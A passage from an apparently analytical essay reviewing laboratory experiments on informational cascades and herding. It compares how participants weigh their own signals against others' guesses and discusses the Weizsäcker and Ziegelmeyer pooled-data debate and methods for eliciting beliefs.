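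By their figures, the Bayesian guess agreed with the person's own ball in 30 of the 79 decisions, and people made it 21 times. In the other 49 it went against both the ball and the count, and people made it only 18 times. Failing to copy is costly in the symmetric game, but the stakes were low in these cases. In the AAB example, B is right only 54 percent of the time. Low stakes should push careless people toward an even split, but people were wrong 31 times out of 49. With so few decisions, luck could explain part of the shortfall from one half.

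Over all decisions in the asymmetric sessions, Bayes' rule matched 78.8 percent of guesses and following one's own ball matched 71.8 percent. Huck and Oechssler add that participants could have reached the Bayesian answer by asking whether the share of b's so far was closer to one in seven or two in seven. This is a fair point about how people think, but it matters little for whether they learn well from others, because the shortcut always gives the Bayesian answer in this design.

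### Putting the question on an exam

Huck and Oechssler also ran their own experiment. Anderson and Holt could not know what participants believed about the people who decided before them, so Huck and Oechssler invented those people and told participants that they had all decided rationally. They put the problem in the final exam of an intermediate microeconomics course that had covered Bayesian decisions, and each of 63 students got one of three versions. The right answer and a good explanation were each worth about 5 percent of the grade.

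To prevent ties, the instructions gave A a 49 percent chance of being correct at the start. In one version, a student sees that one other person chose B and then receives a clue for A. Each person's clue is right 90 percent of the time, so the two clues cancel, and the best guess is B because it started with slightly better odds. In another version, a student sees that four people in a row chose B and has a clue for A that is slightly more accurate than theirs. Only the first choice reveals anything, because everyone after the first person would have chosen B with either clue. The student's own clue is stronger than the first person's, so the best guess is A.

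Of the 63 students, 29 (46 percent) chose the Bayesian answer. (Huck and Oechssler's text gives 53 percent, but their table adds up to 46.) Forty-five students (71 percent) followed their own clue. None of the 42 students with the two versions where the Bayesian answer was to copy explained it correctly, but 3 of the 21 with the BBBB version did. About a quarter of all the students tried Bayes' rule and got it wrong, and about 40 percent considered only their own clue or gave it too much weight.

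The BBBB version is a weak test of Bayes' rule because following one's own clue also gives the right answer. In *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005) therefore wrote three tasks in which the Bayesian answer always goes against the person's own clue. They gave all three to 227 business students in Wolfsburg, Germany, for bonus points on a later exam. Other students valued the full set of points at about 70 euros on average.

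The table compares the two experiments. The last column gives the signal weight at which a person who makes no other mistake starts to get the task wrong.

| Experiment | Guesses seen | Others' clues right | Own clue | Best answer | Chance it is right | Students who chose it | Signal weight that causes an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | B | 90% | a, right 90% | B | 51% | 29% | above 1.02 |
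| Exam | AA | 60% | b, right 65% | A | 54% | 33% | above 1.25 |
| Exam | BBBB | 60% | a, right 65% | A | 54% | 76% | below 0.72 |
| Repetition | B | 80% | a, right 80% | B | 51% | 41% | above 1.03 |
| Repetition | ABB | 65% | a, right 65% | B | 51% | 42% | above 1.06 |
| Repetition | AA | 60% | b, right 65% | A | 54% | 26% | above 1.25 |

In the repetition, students gave the Bayesian answer in 248 of 681 decisions, or 36 percent. Coin tosses would have done better, so the students systematically favored their own clue. Only 58 of the 248 correct answers came with a correct explanation. Among the students who answered correctly, 38 said they had gone with the majority, 26 said they had gone by the starting odds and 26 said they had guessed. Fifteen postgraduates did little better with 36 hours and permission to consult textbooks, experts and one another, getting 17 of 45 answers right.

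Spiwoks and colleagues conclude that the cascades Anderson and Holt saw were probably illusory, produced by people who happened to agree for various bad reasons. The students' explanations do show that few of them could do the calculation. But the tasks are so finely balanced that almost any lean toward one's own clue produces a wrong answer. In the first exam task, a student who thinks there is a one-in-200 chance that the earlier person picked the wrong action by mistake ought to follow their own clue. The instructions ruled this out by stating that the earlier people were rational, so the students who followed their own clue were wrong. Still, these tasks can detect a small bias but can't distinguish it from a large one.

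A moderate bias would explain both sets of results. In the symmetric urn game, a person who gives their own clue a weight of 1.5 and makes no other mistake would copy after seeing AA and drawing a b, because the odds would still be 1.4:1 for A. Most of Anderson and Holt's participants also copied. The same person would get five of the six exam tasks wrong and the BBBB task right, as most students did. A person who always follows their own clue would give the same exam answers but would never copy in the urn game. The students' answers are therefore weak evidence for the simple rule that Huck and Oechssler favor over Bayes' rule.

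The BBBB task also tests for redundancy neglect. A student who took the four B's for four separate clues would have odds of about 0.35:1 for A and answer B. Only 5 of 21 students answered B. Some of the others may have overweighted their own clue so heavily that it hid the error, but there is no sign here that a long run of B's unduly swayed people.

### Clues of different strengths

In the urn game with symmetric balls, the second person often faces even odds, so neither guess is a mistake. Experimenters can avoid this by varying the strength of the clues. In *Information Aggregation with Random Ordering*, Nöth and Weber (2003) gave participants private clues of varying quality, and each participant knew the quality of their own clue.

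Suppose half the clues are right 80 percent of the time and half are right 60 percent of the time, the strengths used in one version of a related experiment in *To Buy Or Not To Buy* (Kraemer and Weber, 2001). The strong clues have a strength of 4 and the weak ones 1.5. Others can't see which kind the first person had, so a first guess of A counts as a clue that is right 70 percent of the time and puts the odds at 2.3:1. A second person with a weak b then has odds of 1.6:1 for A and should copy. A second person with a strong b has odds of 0.6:1 and should not. Someone with a strong b should copy only after the first three people have all guessed A. One history can therefore test both whether people copy when they should and whether they follow their own clue when they should.

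Nöth and Weber found that participants were overconfident about their own clues. According to their abstract, this overconfidence helped to keep guesses informative but generally lowered welfare. The result is a useful check on the theoretical argument that mild overconfidence can make a group better informed. The people who gain are those who guess later, and a laboratory line has few of them.

Sasaki (2005), in *Signal Qualities, Order of Decisions, and Informational Cascades*, had 66 students at Keio University in Japan guess one after another in groups of six. Each student's ball indicated the right answer 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 or 80 percent of the time, and everyone knew how reliable each one was. The student with the most reliable ball went first in some rounds, and the student with the least reliable ball went first in others.

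When the person with the strongest ball guesses first, everyone else should copy that guess. The first ball has a strength of 4 and the second a strength of 3, so if they disagree, the odds favor copying by only 4:3. In 9 of 60 rounds, the second person wrongly followed their own ball. The two balls disagree about 35 percent of the time, so roughly four in ten of the people who faced a conflict got it wrong. Almost nobody made this mistake from the third place on, where people's own balls are weaker still. A signal weight above 1.26 is enough to make the second person follow their own ball, while the third would need a weight above 1.6 even if they learned nothing from the second guess.

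Participants were right 82 percent of the time when the person with the best ball guessed first and 69 percent when the person with the worst ball did. Perfect Bayesians would average 80 percent and about 69 percent, respectively. The draws may have been a little lucky, but departures from Bayes' rule clearly reduced participants' accuracy very little. The order of guessing mattered far more. Everyone followed their own ball in 58 percent of rounds when the person with the worst ball guessed first, compared with 20 percent when the person with the best ball did.

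Practice doesn't seem to change people's guesses much either. Sasaki found no systematic improvement between the first two and last two rounds of a session. By Huck and Oechssler's count, Anderson and Holt's participants made 84 Bayesian guesses out of 108 in their first two rounds and 89 out of 108 in their last two. The feedback is poor, though, because participants learn which urn was used, and a person who rightly copies at q = 2/3 is still wrong one time in three.

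### Changing the reward

In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) used three payment rules to test whether people would copy less if they had a reason to. Under the standard rule, which pays each person for a correct guess, they reproduced Anderson and Holt's cascades. Goeree and colleagues tabulated 89 of Hung and Plott's sequences, each with ten people, and found that 70 percent had an unbroken run through the sixth guess and 62 percent through the tenth.

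Under a majority rule, people earned money if most of the group guessed correctly, and cascades became much rarer. Sensible players would behave this way, because following their own ball adds new information to the group's vote and copying adds none. The third rule paid people more for agreeing with the majority than for being right, and substantial cascades appeared.

So participants respond to how copying affects them and others. This complicates the evidence that participants overweight their own signals in the standard game, because someone who cares a little about those later in the line may deliberately follow a b signal after two A choices. Concern for others can't explain why the exam students leaned toward their own clues, since nobody came after them.

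### Lines of twenty and forty

A run of identical guesses has little time to break in a sequence of only six. Goeree and colleagues ran the game with lines of 20 and 40 people at Caltech and UCLA in 2002 and 2003. Each of the two urns held nine balls, five or six of which matched the urn, so q, the chance that a drawn ball matched its urn, was 5/9 or 2/3. One participant rolled a die to choose the urn. The others each picked one of nine gray balls on a screen to see its color. They then guessed one at a time in random order, and each guess appeared immediately on all the screens. A correct guess paid $1.00 and a wrong one $0.10. The experiment produced 322 sequences and 8,760 guesses.

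Under the equilibrium benchmark, nearly every sequence should have a permanent run by the tenth guess, and line length and signal precision should barely matter. The first four rows of the table show how many sequences' first runs were still unbroken.

| | q = 5/9, 20 people | q = 5/9, 40 people | q = 2/3, 20 people | q = 2/3, 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken after 6 guesses | 36% | 36% | 50% | 53% |
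| Unbroken after 10 guesses | 15% | 14% | 31% | 42% |
| Unbroken after 20 guesses | 4% | 2% | 13% | 32% |
| Unbroken after 40 guesses | | 0% | | 13% |
| Average number of runs per sequence | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Average length of broken runs on the right urn | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| Average length of broken runs on the wrong urn | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Estimated signal weight | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

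Only 25 of the 322 sequences had a run that started and never broke, and in two of those everyone guessed the wrong urn. Goeree and colleagues call all these runs cascades, but they identify them from the guesses alone, when one urn is two guesses ahead. Strictly speaking, the runs are herds, and many of the people in them were still using the ball they had drawn.

The length of the line explains much of the contrast with Anderson and Holt. At q = 2/3, about half the runs in Goeree and colleagues' longer lines had survived to the sixth guess, compared with 64 percent in Anderson and Holt's sessions. If Goeree and colleagues had stopped there, they would have found a similar but weaker pattern.

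In 84 percent of breaks, the person who broke the run held a ball that disagreed with it. The next people in line treated a break as informative, and more than 75 percent of the guesses immediately after one matched the guesser's own ball. About 90 percent of people whose ball agreed with the old run went back to it, while people whose ball matched the breaker's guess followed their ball only 32 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the version.

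Breaks were much more common with weak balls. At q = 5/9, more people draw a ball that disagrees with a correct run, which creates more chances for a break. The gain from copying is also smaller. Assuming equilibrium play, a person who sees AA and draws a b earns on average 10 cents more by copying than by following the ball at q = 5/9, and 30 cents more at q = 2/3. In a single extra session with q = 3/4, where the gain would be 45 cents at the same rates of pay, 28 of 30 sequences had a run that never broke, which fits the theory of perfect cascades very well.

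After a break, a new run usually formed, and usually on the same urn. Goeree and colleagues track runs by counting one urn's lead over the other. A lead of two starts a run, guesses that follow the run don't change the lead, and a guess that breaks it cuts the lead to one. After a run on A breaks, one more A is enough to restart it, as in AABA, while switching to a run on B takes three more B's, as in AABBBB.

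When a run broke and another followed, the new run switched urns less than 6 percent of the time if the first had been on the right urn, and just over 21 percent of the time if it had been on the wrong one. The paper's title, *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, refers to this difference. Over a long line of people, it moves the group toward the right urn, since wrong runs are also shorter. But after a wrong run broke, the next run was on the same wrong urn nearly four times in five, partly because the counting rule makes a return to the same urn much easier to record than a switch.

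People who drew a misleading ball guessed correctly more often the later they came in the line, so the group kept accumulating information, which it would not do in equilibrium.

Goeree and colleagues first fitted the quantal response model on its own, then added a weight on each person's own signal, which improved the fit sharply. They estimate this weight at 2.46 across all four versions, with a standard error of 0.10. A person with this weight and no random error treats a ball that is right two times in three as if it were right about 85 percent of the time.

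I doubt that 2.46 is a constant of human nature, because the estimates run from 1.7 to 3.0 across the four versions, and Anderson and Holt's data give 1.5. The weight is higher for the weaker balls, which suggests that people treat a 5/9 ball as a fairly good clue rather than multiplying all evidence by a fixed amount. The figure also depends on what other errors the model allows. When Goeree and colleagues let participants in their model differ in how many steps ahead they reason, with some guessing at random, the best-fitting weight fell to 1.81 and the fit improved again. The weight stayed well above 1 in every combination they tried, so the direction of the bias is much more certain than its size.

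### What a guess leaves hidden

All of these estimates come from a small part of the data. The first person to guess has no history to weigh, and someone who sees an even split is in much the same position. Within a run that starts with AA at q = 2/3, the next ball agrees with the run 60 percent of the time on average, so only about 40 percent of guessers in such a run have a ball that conflicts with it. Even their guesses show only whether their signal weight is above or below a threshold. If someone who makes no random errors sees AA, draws a b and copies, their signal weight is below 2, but it could be 1 or 1.9. If they guess B instead, it could be 2.1 or 10.

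Random errors make guesses even harder to interpret. Someone may refuse to follow others because they give their own information a lot of weight or because they click carelessly, and researchers need a model of errors to estimate how many refusals have each cause. Kraemer and Weber point out a similar problem in earlier experiments in which people could buy extra clues. Participants only predicted which of two states was true, so researchers could not measure how much weight they gave each source of information.

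When the ball agrees with the history, researchers can't learn anything about the weights from the guess. Suppose four people each see the history AA, draw an a, and guess A. The first is a Bayesian and puts the odds for A at 8:1. The second ignores the earlier guesses and puts them at 2:1, the third ignores the ball and puts them at 4:1, and the fourth gives the ball a weight of 2.46 and puts them at 22:1.

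## Pooled data: how much people lose by not following others

A single experiment yields few guesses in which a person's own signal conflicts with a given history of earlier choices, so Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments. The pooled data cover 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to the article as quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *The Wisdom Of Others* on Overcoming Bias.

Participants always chose between two actions, and each choice could pay only one of two amounts. The guess more likely to win was therefore best for everyone, whatever their attitude to risk. With a third option, such as a safe payment for not guessing, a cautious person might decline to copy others for reasons unrelated to learning from them, which is why Ziegelmeyer and colleagues excluded an experiment with three actions from their own pool.

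### How the method works

1. Sort the decisions into situations. Two decisions belong to the same situation if the participants were in the same version of the same experiment, saw the same history, and had the same private signal.
2. Look up the true state each time the situation occurred. Suppose 40 people saw AA and drew a b, and the urn was A in 24 of those rounds. If all 40 had guessed A, 24 would have won, so contradicting the ball would have paid 0.60 of the prize on average. Following it would have paid 0.40.
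3. Count how many people contradicted their signal. If 14 of the 40 guessed A, the share is 35 percent.
4. Plot the share against the payoff for every situation, and fit a curve through the points.

The second step works because the prize depends only on a person's own guess and the urn. The experimenters know which urn they used, so they can calculate what the guess a person rejected would have paid.

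The method only requires counting how often each urn was behind each history. It needs no model of how other people reason, because their reasoning has already affected the counts. If the first two guessers are careless, the history AA comes up more often when the urn is B, and the estimated payoff of copying falls. It also falls if the second guesser tends to copy the first.

The hypothesis tested is *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the chance of winning match the actual chances, given everything they can see. People with rational expectations may still be careless, but, as in the quantal response model, they make the better guess more than half the time. However careless they are, the curve should therefore pass through the point where the payoff is 0.5 and the share is 50 percent. If it reaches 50 percent only at a higher payoff, people rely too much on their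 own signals.

The method simplifies by treating each round as a separate game. It pools a participant's first guess of the session with their last, so it measures average performance and does not show whether people improve.

### What Weizsäcker found

The share of participants who contradicted their own signal reached 50 percent when the payoff from doing so was 0.68. The average participant contradicted their signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above about 2:1, whereas rational expectations imply a threshold of 1:1. When contradicting the signal paid more than following it, participants contradicted it 44 percent of the time.

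A threshold of 0.68 is high. Suppose the third person sees AA and draws a b at q = 2/3. If the first two people made no mistakes, copying them wins 67 percent of the time, twice as often as guessing B. Yet a group of people with this threshold would split about evenly between the two guesses. If the first two people made some mistakes, copying wins less often, and most of the group would refuse to copy.

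The threshold can also be converted into a signal weight. If everyone had drawn a ball with q = 2/3 and their only error were overweighting it, a threshold of 0.68 would correspond to a weight of about 2.1. Goeree and colleagues estimated weights of 1.7 and 2.0 for balls of that precision. But a fixed weight implies a different threshold for each precision. A person with a weight of 2 should contradict a 5/9 ball once the odds against it pass 1.25:1, but an 80 percent ball only once they pass 4:1. The 13 experiments used signals of various precisions, so the 2:1 figure is an average over situations that may have had quite different thresholds.

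In the regressions in Weizsäcker's web appendix, people in the third position or later made the better guess 29 percentage points less often when the majority of earlier guesses contradicted their signal. Part of the gap arises because the two possible guesses differ less in expected payoff when the evidence conflicts, so mistakes cost less. Holding the payoffs constant reduces the gap to between 14 and 20 points.

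### When the estimated payoff is wrong

The method's weak point is the payoff estimated in the second step. If a situation occurred only 15 times, the share of those rounds in which the urn was A may be far from the true chance, just as 15 coin tosses can easily produce ten heads. Many situations occurred even less often, because the number of possible histories doubles with each guess. Of the 29,923 decisions, 21,670 were in situations that occurred more than once, and only 7,291 were in ones that occurred more than 100 times.

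Luck inflates some estimates and lowers others, but these errors don't cancel out here because following one's own signal really is the better choice in most situations. Suppose there are 100 situations, each occurring 15 times, and all the participants are perfect Bayesians who know the true chances. Contradicting the signal has a true 40 percent chance of winning in 80 of the situations and a 60 percent chance in the other 20.

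In about 17 of the 80 situations where following the signal is right, the signal will by chance be wrong in at least 8 of the 15 rounds. The same will happen in about 16 of the 20 situations where copying is right. Copying will therefore seem better to the researcher in 33 situations, although following the signal is right in 17 of them. Perfect Bayesians follow their signals in those 17, so they will seem to make the better guess in only 48 percent of the 33 situations. In the other 67, they will seem to make it 94 percent of the time. The researcher would conclude that they are reluctant to copy, even though they made no mistakes.

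With 101 occurrences of each situation instead of 15, the same perfect players would appear to be right about 92 percent of the time when copying seems to be the better choice. So the amount of data per situation matters much more than the total number of decisions.

Weizsäcker checked for this problem in two ways. One check drops the rarer situations. The other uses an instrumental variable regression, a standard way to correct for noise in an estimated quantity. Noise in the estimated payoffs spreads similar situations over a wide range, which makes the fitted line too flat. The line then reaches 50 percent at too high a payoff, which exaggerates people's reluctance to copy.

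The table shows the payoff at which half the participants contradict their signal, calculated from the regression results in the appendix. The first row uses a curve and the others use straight lines.

| Situations included | Decisions | Threshold, ordinary regression | Threshold, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred more than once | 21,670 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Occurred more than 10 times | 15,734 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
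| Occurred more than 30 times | 11,946 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Occurred more than 100 times | 7,291 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| More than once, without Nöth and Weber's data | 11,836 | above 1 | 0.65 |

In the last row, noise flattens the line so much that, without correction, it would not reach 50 percent at any possible payoff. The corrected line reaches 50 percent at a payoff of 0.65. This row also shows how much the collection depends on one experiment. Nöth and Weber's data supply 9,834 of the 21,670 decisions in the first row, or 45 percent.

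The corrected thresholds stay between 0.65 and 0.70, and every version of the regression rejects rational expectations. The test statistic is always at least 12 in absolute value, far above the usual significance cutoff of 2, so noise can't explain the whole result. The exact threshold is less certain, partly because the regression fits a straight line to behavior that should follow an S-shaped curve. A line fitted mostly to situations where few people copy, and where the curve is nearly flat, will tend to reach 50 percent too late even without noise.

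### Using what the experimenter already knows

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found a more basic problem. They showed algebraically that Weizsäcker's estimated payoff combines the starting odds, the precision of the signals, and how people with each signal behaved after each history. Participants know the first two, but Weizsäcker's method in effect re-estimates them from the draws that happened to occur.

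The first guesser in a round should always follow their signal. But if b balls happened to come up mostly in rounds when the urn was A, the estimated payoffs will wrongly favor guessing A for first guessers who drew a b. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found this kind of error in four experimental treatments in the pool. A first guesser who correctly followed such a signal in one of those treatments would be counted as having made a mistake.

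Their remedy is to use the known values and estimate only people's behavior. Suppose q = 2/3, and the records show that 95 percent of first guessers with an a guess A, as do 5 percent of those with a b. The chance of a first guess of A is then 65 percent if the urn is A and 35 percent if it is B, so the strength of that guess is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Suppose also that after a first guess of A, 95 percent of second guessers with an a guess A, as do 20 percent of those with a b. The strength of the second A is then 0.70/0.45, or about 1.56. Multiplying these strengths and dividing by 2 for the third person's own b gives odds of 1.44:1 for A, so copying wins 59 percent of the time.

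This estimate still requires no theory of why people guessed as they did. It still contains some noise because the percentages come from a limited number of guesses, but it no longer contains noise from the urns and balls. In the urn game, the first two guessers' behavior is also easier to estimate than the payoff after AA and a b, because every round has a first and a second guess, but only some rounds reach AA and a b.

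Ziegelmeyer and colleagues pooled 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, again from 13 experiments. They dropped some pilot sessions and some rounds in which a participant declined a signal, and added two newer datasets. About 95 percent of these decisions are also in Weizsäcker's pool, so differences in the results come mainly from the method.

They first tested both methods on simulated players who followed the quantal response model and so were known to have no bias toward their own signals. The simulations used the same experiments and situations as the pool. One set of players was very careless (λ = 1.5) and the other was careful (λ = 15). Goeree and colleagues estimated a λ of about 6 for real people. The table compares each method's results for the simulated players with the figures for real participants reported by Weizsäcker and by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues.

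| Players | Threshold, estimated precisions | Threshold, known precisions | Better guess made when copying pays, estimated precisions | Better guess made when copying pays, known precisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, careless | 0.66 | 0.50 | 47% | 56% |
| Simulated, careful | 0.56 | 0.50 | 61% | 88% |
| Real participants | 0.68 | 0.61 | 44% | 60% |

With estimated precisions, unbiased players look biased. The careless ones produce a threshold of 0.66 and choose correctly 47 percent of the time, nearly the same as Weizsäcker's figures for real people. This is a problem for the original method, because a researcher could not tell from those two numbers whether participants overvalued their own signals or just made many random errors.

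The simulations also show that individual estimates can be far off. With careful players, the true payoff from contradicting one's signal was at most 0.78 in every situation, but Weizsäcker's method gave estimates from 0 to 1.

### What remains after the correction

Real participants did not behave like unbiased players even with known precisions. Half of them contradicted their signal when doing so had a payoff of 0.61, or odds of about 1.6:1 against the signal. At q = 2/3 this corresponds to a signal weight of about 1.65, compared with 2.1 for Weizsäcker's figure. These odds are also above the 1.44:1 that the third person faces after seeing AA in the example, so a group with this threshold would still mostly refuse to copy there.

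Participants made the better choice 60 percent of the time when that meant copying others and 92 percent of the time when it meant following their own signal. Carelessness can't explain this 32-point gap. Careless simulated players made the better choice 56 percent of the time when copying was better and 64 percent when it wasn't, and careful ones did so 88 and 96 percent of the time, a gap of 8 points in both cases. Some gap is expected because the stakes are usually lower when the evidence conflicts, but the gap for real participants is about four times as large.

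These results come from about half the pooled data. To limit noise, the plot behind the threshold covers only situations that occurred more than ten times, which leaves 358 situations and 16,022 decisions. Rarer histories, such as long and mixed sequences, are mostly missing. Whether people handle those better or worse is hard to say from pooled data, since nobody can estimate the right answer precisely for a situation that came up twice.

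The correction also changed one of Weizsäcker's conclusions about when people learn well. In Weizsäcker's data, early players usually kept to their own signals after a unanimous run, but later ones learned from the others fairly quickly. Weizsäcker took this to mean that people are better at interpreting strong, unambiguous evidence. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues confirmed that people do better after unanimous runs, but found that this is because copying has a larger payoff then. Copying a long unanimous run wins more often than copying a divided history, so even someone whose threshold for copying is fixed and too high will copy more often after the run. With payoffs held constant, they found no further advantage from unanimity.

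Weizsäcker's appendix hints at this. People made the better guess about 10 percentage points more often after a unanimous history. The difference fell to 7 points after controlling for payoffs, and to under 4 after correcting for noise in the payoff estimates. When payoffs are measured badly, a regression attributes some of their effect to anything correlated with high payoffs, including unanimity. Even after the noise correction, though, Weizsäcker found an extra advantage of about 8 points for later players who saw a unanimous run, so the two analyses disagree on this point.

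People were still significantly less likely to make the better guess when most earlier choices contradicted their signal, even when payoffs were equal.

### How much money they lost

The two sides also published figures for lost earnings, which are much closer than they look. In the 2008 working paper, Weizsäcker reported that participants earned 53 percent of the possible payoff when they should have contradicted their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report 87 percent for such situations, and 93 percent for situations where people should have followed their signal.

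The two percentages have different denominators. Weizsäcker's 53 percent is a share of the whole prize, and random guessing earns 50 percent on that scale because it wins half the time. The 87 percent is a share of what the better guess would have earned on average. That average is less than the whole prize because the better guess often loses, so random guessing earns much more than 50 percent on this second scale.

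Suppose that in every situation where copying pays, the better guess wins 60 percent of the time and participants choose it 60 percent of the time. They then win 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent, of the rounds. This is 52 percent on Weizsäcker's scale and 87 percent (0.52 / 0.60) on the other.

| What people do when copying is the better guess | Share of the whole prize | Share of attainable earnings |
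|---|---|---|
| Always copy | 60% | 100% |
| Copy 60 percent of the time | 52% | 87% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 83% |
| Always follow their own signal | 40% | 67% |

So a person could earn 87 percent of the attainable amount while doing barely better than a coin toss. The example slightly understates how well participants do. People copy more often when copying wins more often, which raises their earnings, so for them to earn 87 percent, the better guess must win somewhat more than 60 percent of the time on average. If it wins 65 percent of the time, a coin toss earns 77 percent of the attainable amount, and participants have covered a bit under half the distance from there to perfect play. In either case, they do much better than people who always follow their own signals.

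Ziegelmeyer and colleagues are right that participants gave up comparable amounts in the two kinds of situation, 13 percent of attainable earnings in one and 7 percent in the other. They conclude that participants were "moderately successful in learning from others". This is a fair description of participants' earnings but a generous one of their skill, because when the two guesses earn 60 and 40 percent of the prize on average, a bad decision loses only 20 percent of it. A participant playing for a dollar would lose an average of 20 cents each time by wrongly refusing to copy, and might reasonably not notice over 15 or 20 rounds.

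Errors near 1:1 cost little, which also affects how to interpret the thresholds. Someone who refuses to copy until the payoff reaches 0.61 loses at most 22 percent of the prize on any decision below that threshold. With a threshold of 0.68, the maximum loss is 36 percent. Raising the threshold from 0.61 to 0.68 matters more for earnings than it might seem, because the mistakes it adds are the most expensive.

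### What both sides accept

Both sides accept that people violate rational expectations and agree on the direction of the average error, but they disagree about its size. In the abstract of the published version of their comment (2013), Ziegelmeyer and colleagues confirm the violation but report significantly smaller departures than Weizsäcker had found. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, summarize the two analyses by saying that cascades do eventually form, though people follow others only when the reward for doing so is large enough.

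The corrected figure of 0.61 is probably a better estimate of the average threshold in these games, because it doesn't rely on re-estimating things the participants already knew. It may still be slightly too high. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' estimates of how people behaved after each history are also noisy, and as before, that noise makes unbiased people look reluctant to follow others. They checked for this with an instrumental variable regression, which still rejected rational expectations.

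Pooled data can't show why people set the threshold too high, because the two researchers' estimates would be the same whether people wanted to look confident, distrusted others, or made arithmetic mistakes. Hanson suggested that people may rely on their own clues to impress observers, since copying signals low confidence in one's own information. A reader of the post thought suspicion more plausible, and proposed that people value others' information half as much as their own. At q = 2/3, that rule gives a threshold of exactly 2:1, and so does counting one's own ball twice.

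More experiments of the usual size would do little to settle the exact threshold, because payoffs have to be estimated separately for each experimental version. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues recommend single experiments in which each participant faces many situations. March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer (2012), in *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?*, collected almost 20,000 decisions this way and found hardly any bias toward people's own signals.

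## Experiments that measure beliefs

When a person's ball agrees with the earlier guesses, their stated probability shows how they weighed the two, but their guess doesn't. After seeing two guesses of A and drawing an a, a Bayesian would put the probability of A at 89 percent, while someone who ignores the earlier guesses would put it at 67 percent.

### Paying people for honest probabilities

People have little reason to think hard about a probability that earns them nothing, so experimenters usually pay for accuracy. De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018, published 2022), in *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment*, asked how likely it was that a good was worth 100 rather than 0, and paid each person, in the experiment's currency,

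100 − 0.01 × (true value − stated number)²

This is a *quadratic scoring rule*. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 percent earns 79 on average by saying 70. Saying 100 earns an average of 70, and saying 50 earns 75 for certain. In general, stating a number d points away from their real belief lowers a person's average earnings by 0.01 × d², so they earn the most on average by stating what they believe.

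Reporting one's true belief pays only slightly better, though. Being 14 points off costs about 2 units, or 14 pence at this experiment's exchange rate, and only three rounds of a session counted toward payment. We should therefore expect noisy answers. Cautious people also have a reason to move their answers toward 50, because an answer of 50 pays the same whatever the truth is.

A second method measures your belief by the price you would pay for a ticket that pays 100 if your guess is right. You name the most you would pay, the experimenter draws a random price, and you buy at that price if it is no higher than your limit. If the ticket is worth 60 to you, a limit of 50 makes you miss bargains at prices between 50 and 60, and a limit of 70 makes you overpay at prices between 60 and 70, so your best choice is to name 60. Gary Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed this mechanism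 in 1964. The price you name depends on your attitude to risk as well as your belief. For example, a cautious person may offer only 45 for a 60 percent chance of winning 100. Prices are therefore better for comparing one person's beliefs in two situations than for measuring either belief.

Asking for both a guess and a probability also helps separate mistakes in forming a belief from mistakes in acting on it. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (Foroughifar, 2021) shows that neither guesses alone nor beliefs alone can do this. Foroughifar asked people after every guess how likely it was to be right. Foroughifar did not pay for these answers because doing so made the sessions too long, but in a pilot, paid and unpaid answers did not differ significantly.

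### Cut-offs, herds and cascades

Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, used a third method. Each person's private signal is a number between −10 and 10, with every value equally likely. A is the right choice if everybody's numbers add up to more than zero, and B if they add up to less. Each person sees earlier choices and names a cut-off before seeing their own number. Their choice is A if the number is above the cut-off and B otherwise.

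The first person should set the cut-off at 0. If that person chooses A, their number was between 0 and 10, or 5 on average, so the second person should choose A with any number above −5. After AA the best cut-off is −7.5, after AAA it is −8.75, and each further A halves the remaining distance to −10. A Bayesian's cut-off never reaches −10, so nobody in this game should ignore their own number. But after four A's, the next person has only a 1 in 32 chance of drawing a number low enough to break the run.

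Smith and Sørensen analyzed this game with graded signals, in which herds must happen but cascades need not. An experimenter who sees only yes-or-no guesses can't distinguish the two, but one who sees cut-offs can. Somebody who sets a cut-off of −10 would choose A with any number, and is in a cascade. Somebody who sets it at −5 and then draws a 3 also chooses A, but has joined a herd while still using their own information.

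Cut-offs also show how much a break from earlier choices should matter. If the third person chooses B after AA, their number was below −7.5, or −8.75 on average. This outweighs the 7.5 expected from the first two people's numbers combined, so the fourth person should set a cut-off of 1.25, which leans slightly toward B.

Çelen and Kariv found that their participants "tend to undervalue sharply the first subjects' decisions", meaning that second people set cut-offs too close to 0. However, a cut-off shows only how much weight people give the earlier choice relative to their own number. A second person who sets it at −2.5 may be counting the first choice at half its value or planning to count their own number twice. Telling these apart requires measuring what people believe before they have any signal of their own.

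### One earlier person and one ball

De Filippis and colleagues took that measure in sessions at University College London. The good is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and each person's ball points to its true value 70 percent of the time, which gives the ball a strength of 7/3. A and B stand for the good's two possible values here, as in the urn game. The first person draws a ball and states the chance of A. The second person sees this number and states a *first belief*, then draws their own ball and states the chance again. The experimenters can then calculate separate weights for the predecessor's statement and the person's own ball. In a control treatment with no predecessor, 36 people drew a ball and stated a belief, and about half the time they then drew a second ball and stated a belief again.

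People who had seen only their own ball showed no general bias. Across their 1,380 stated beliefs, from both the social game and the control, the median signal weight was 1.00. But not everybody was Bayesian. About a third of those who drew a ball for A came within five points of the Bayesian answer of 70, while 13 percent said 100 and 9 percent stayed at 50. In a quarter of all the statements, the weight was above 2.05, so people treated one ball as more than two.

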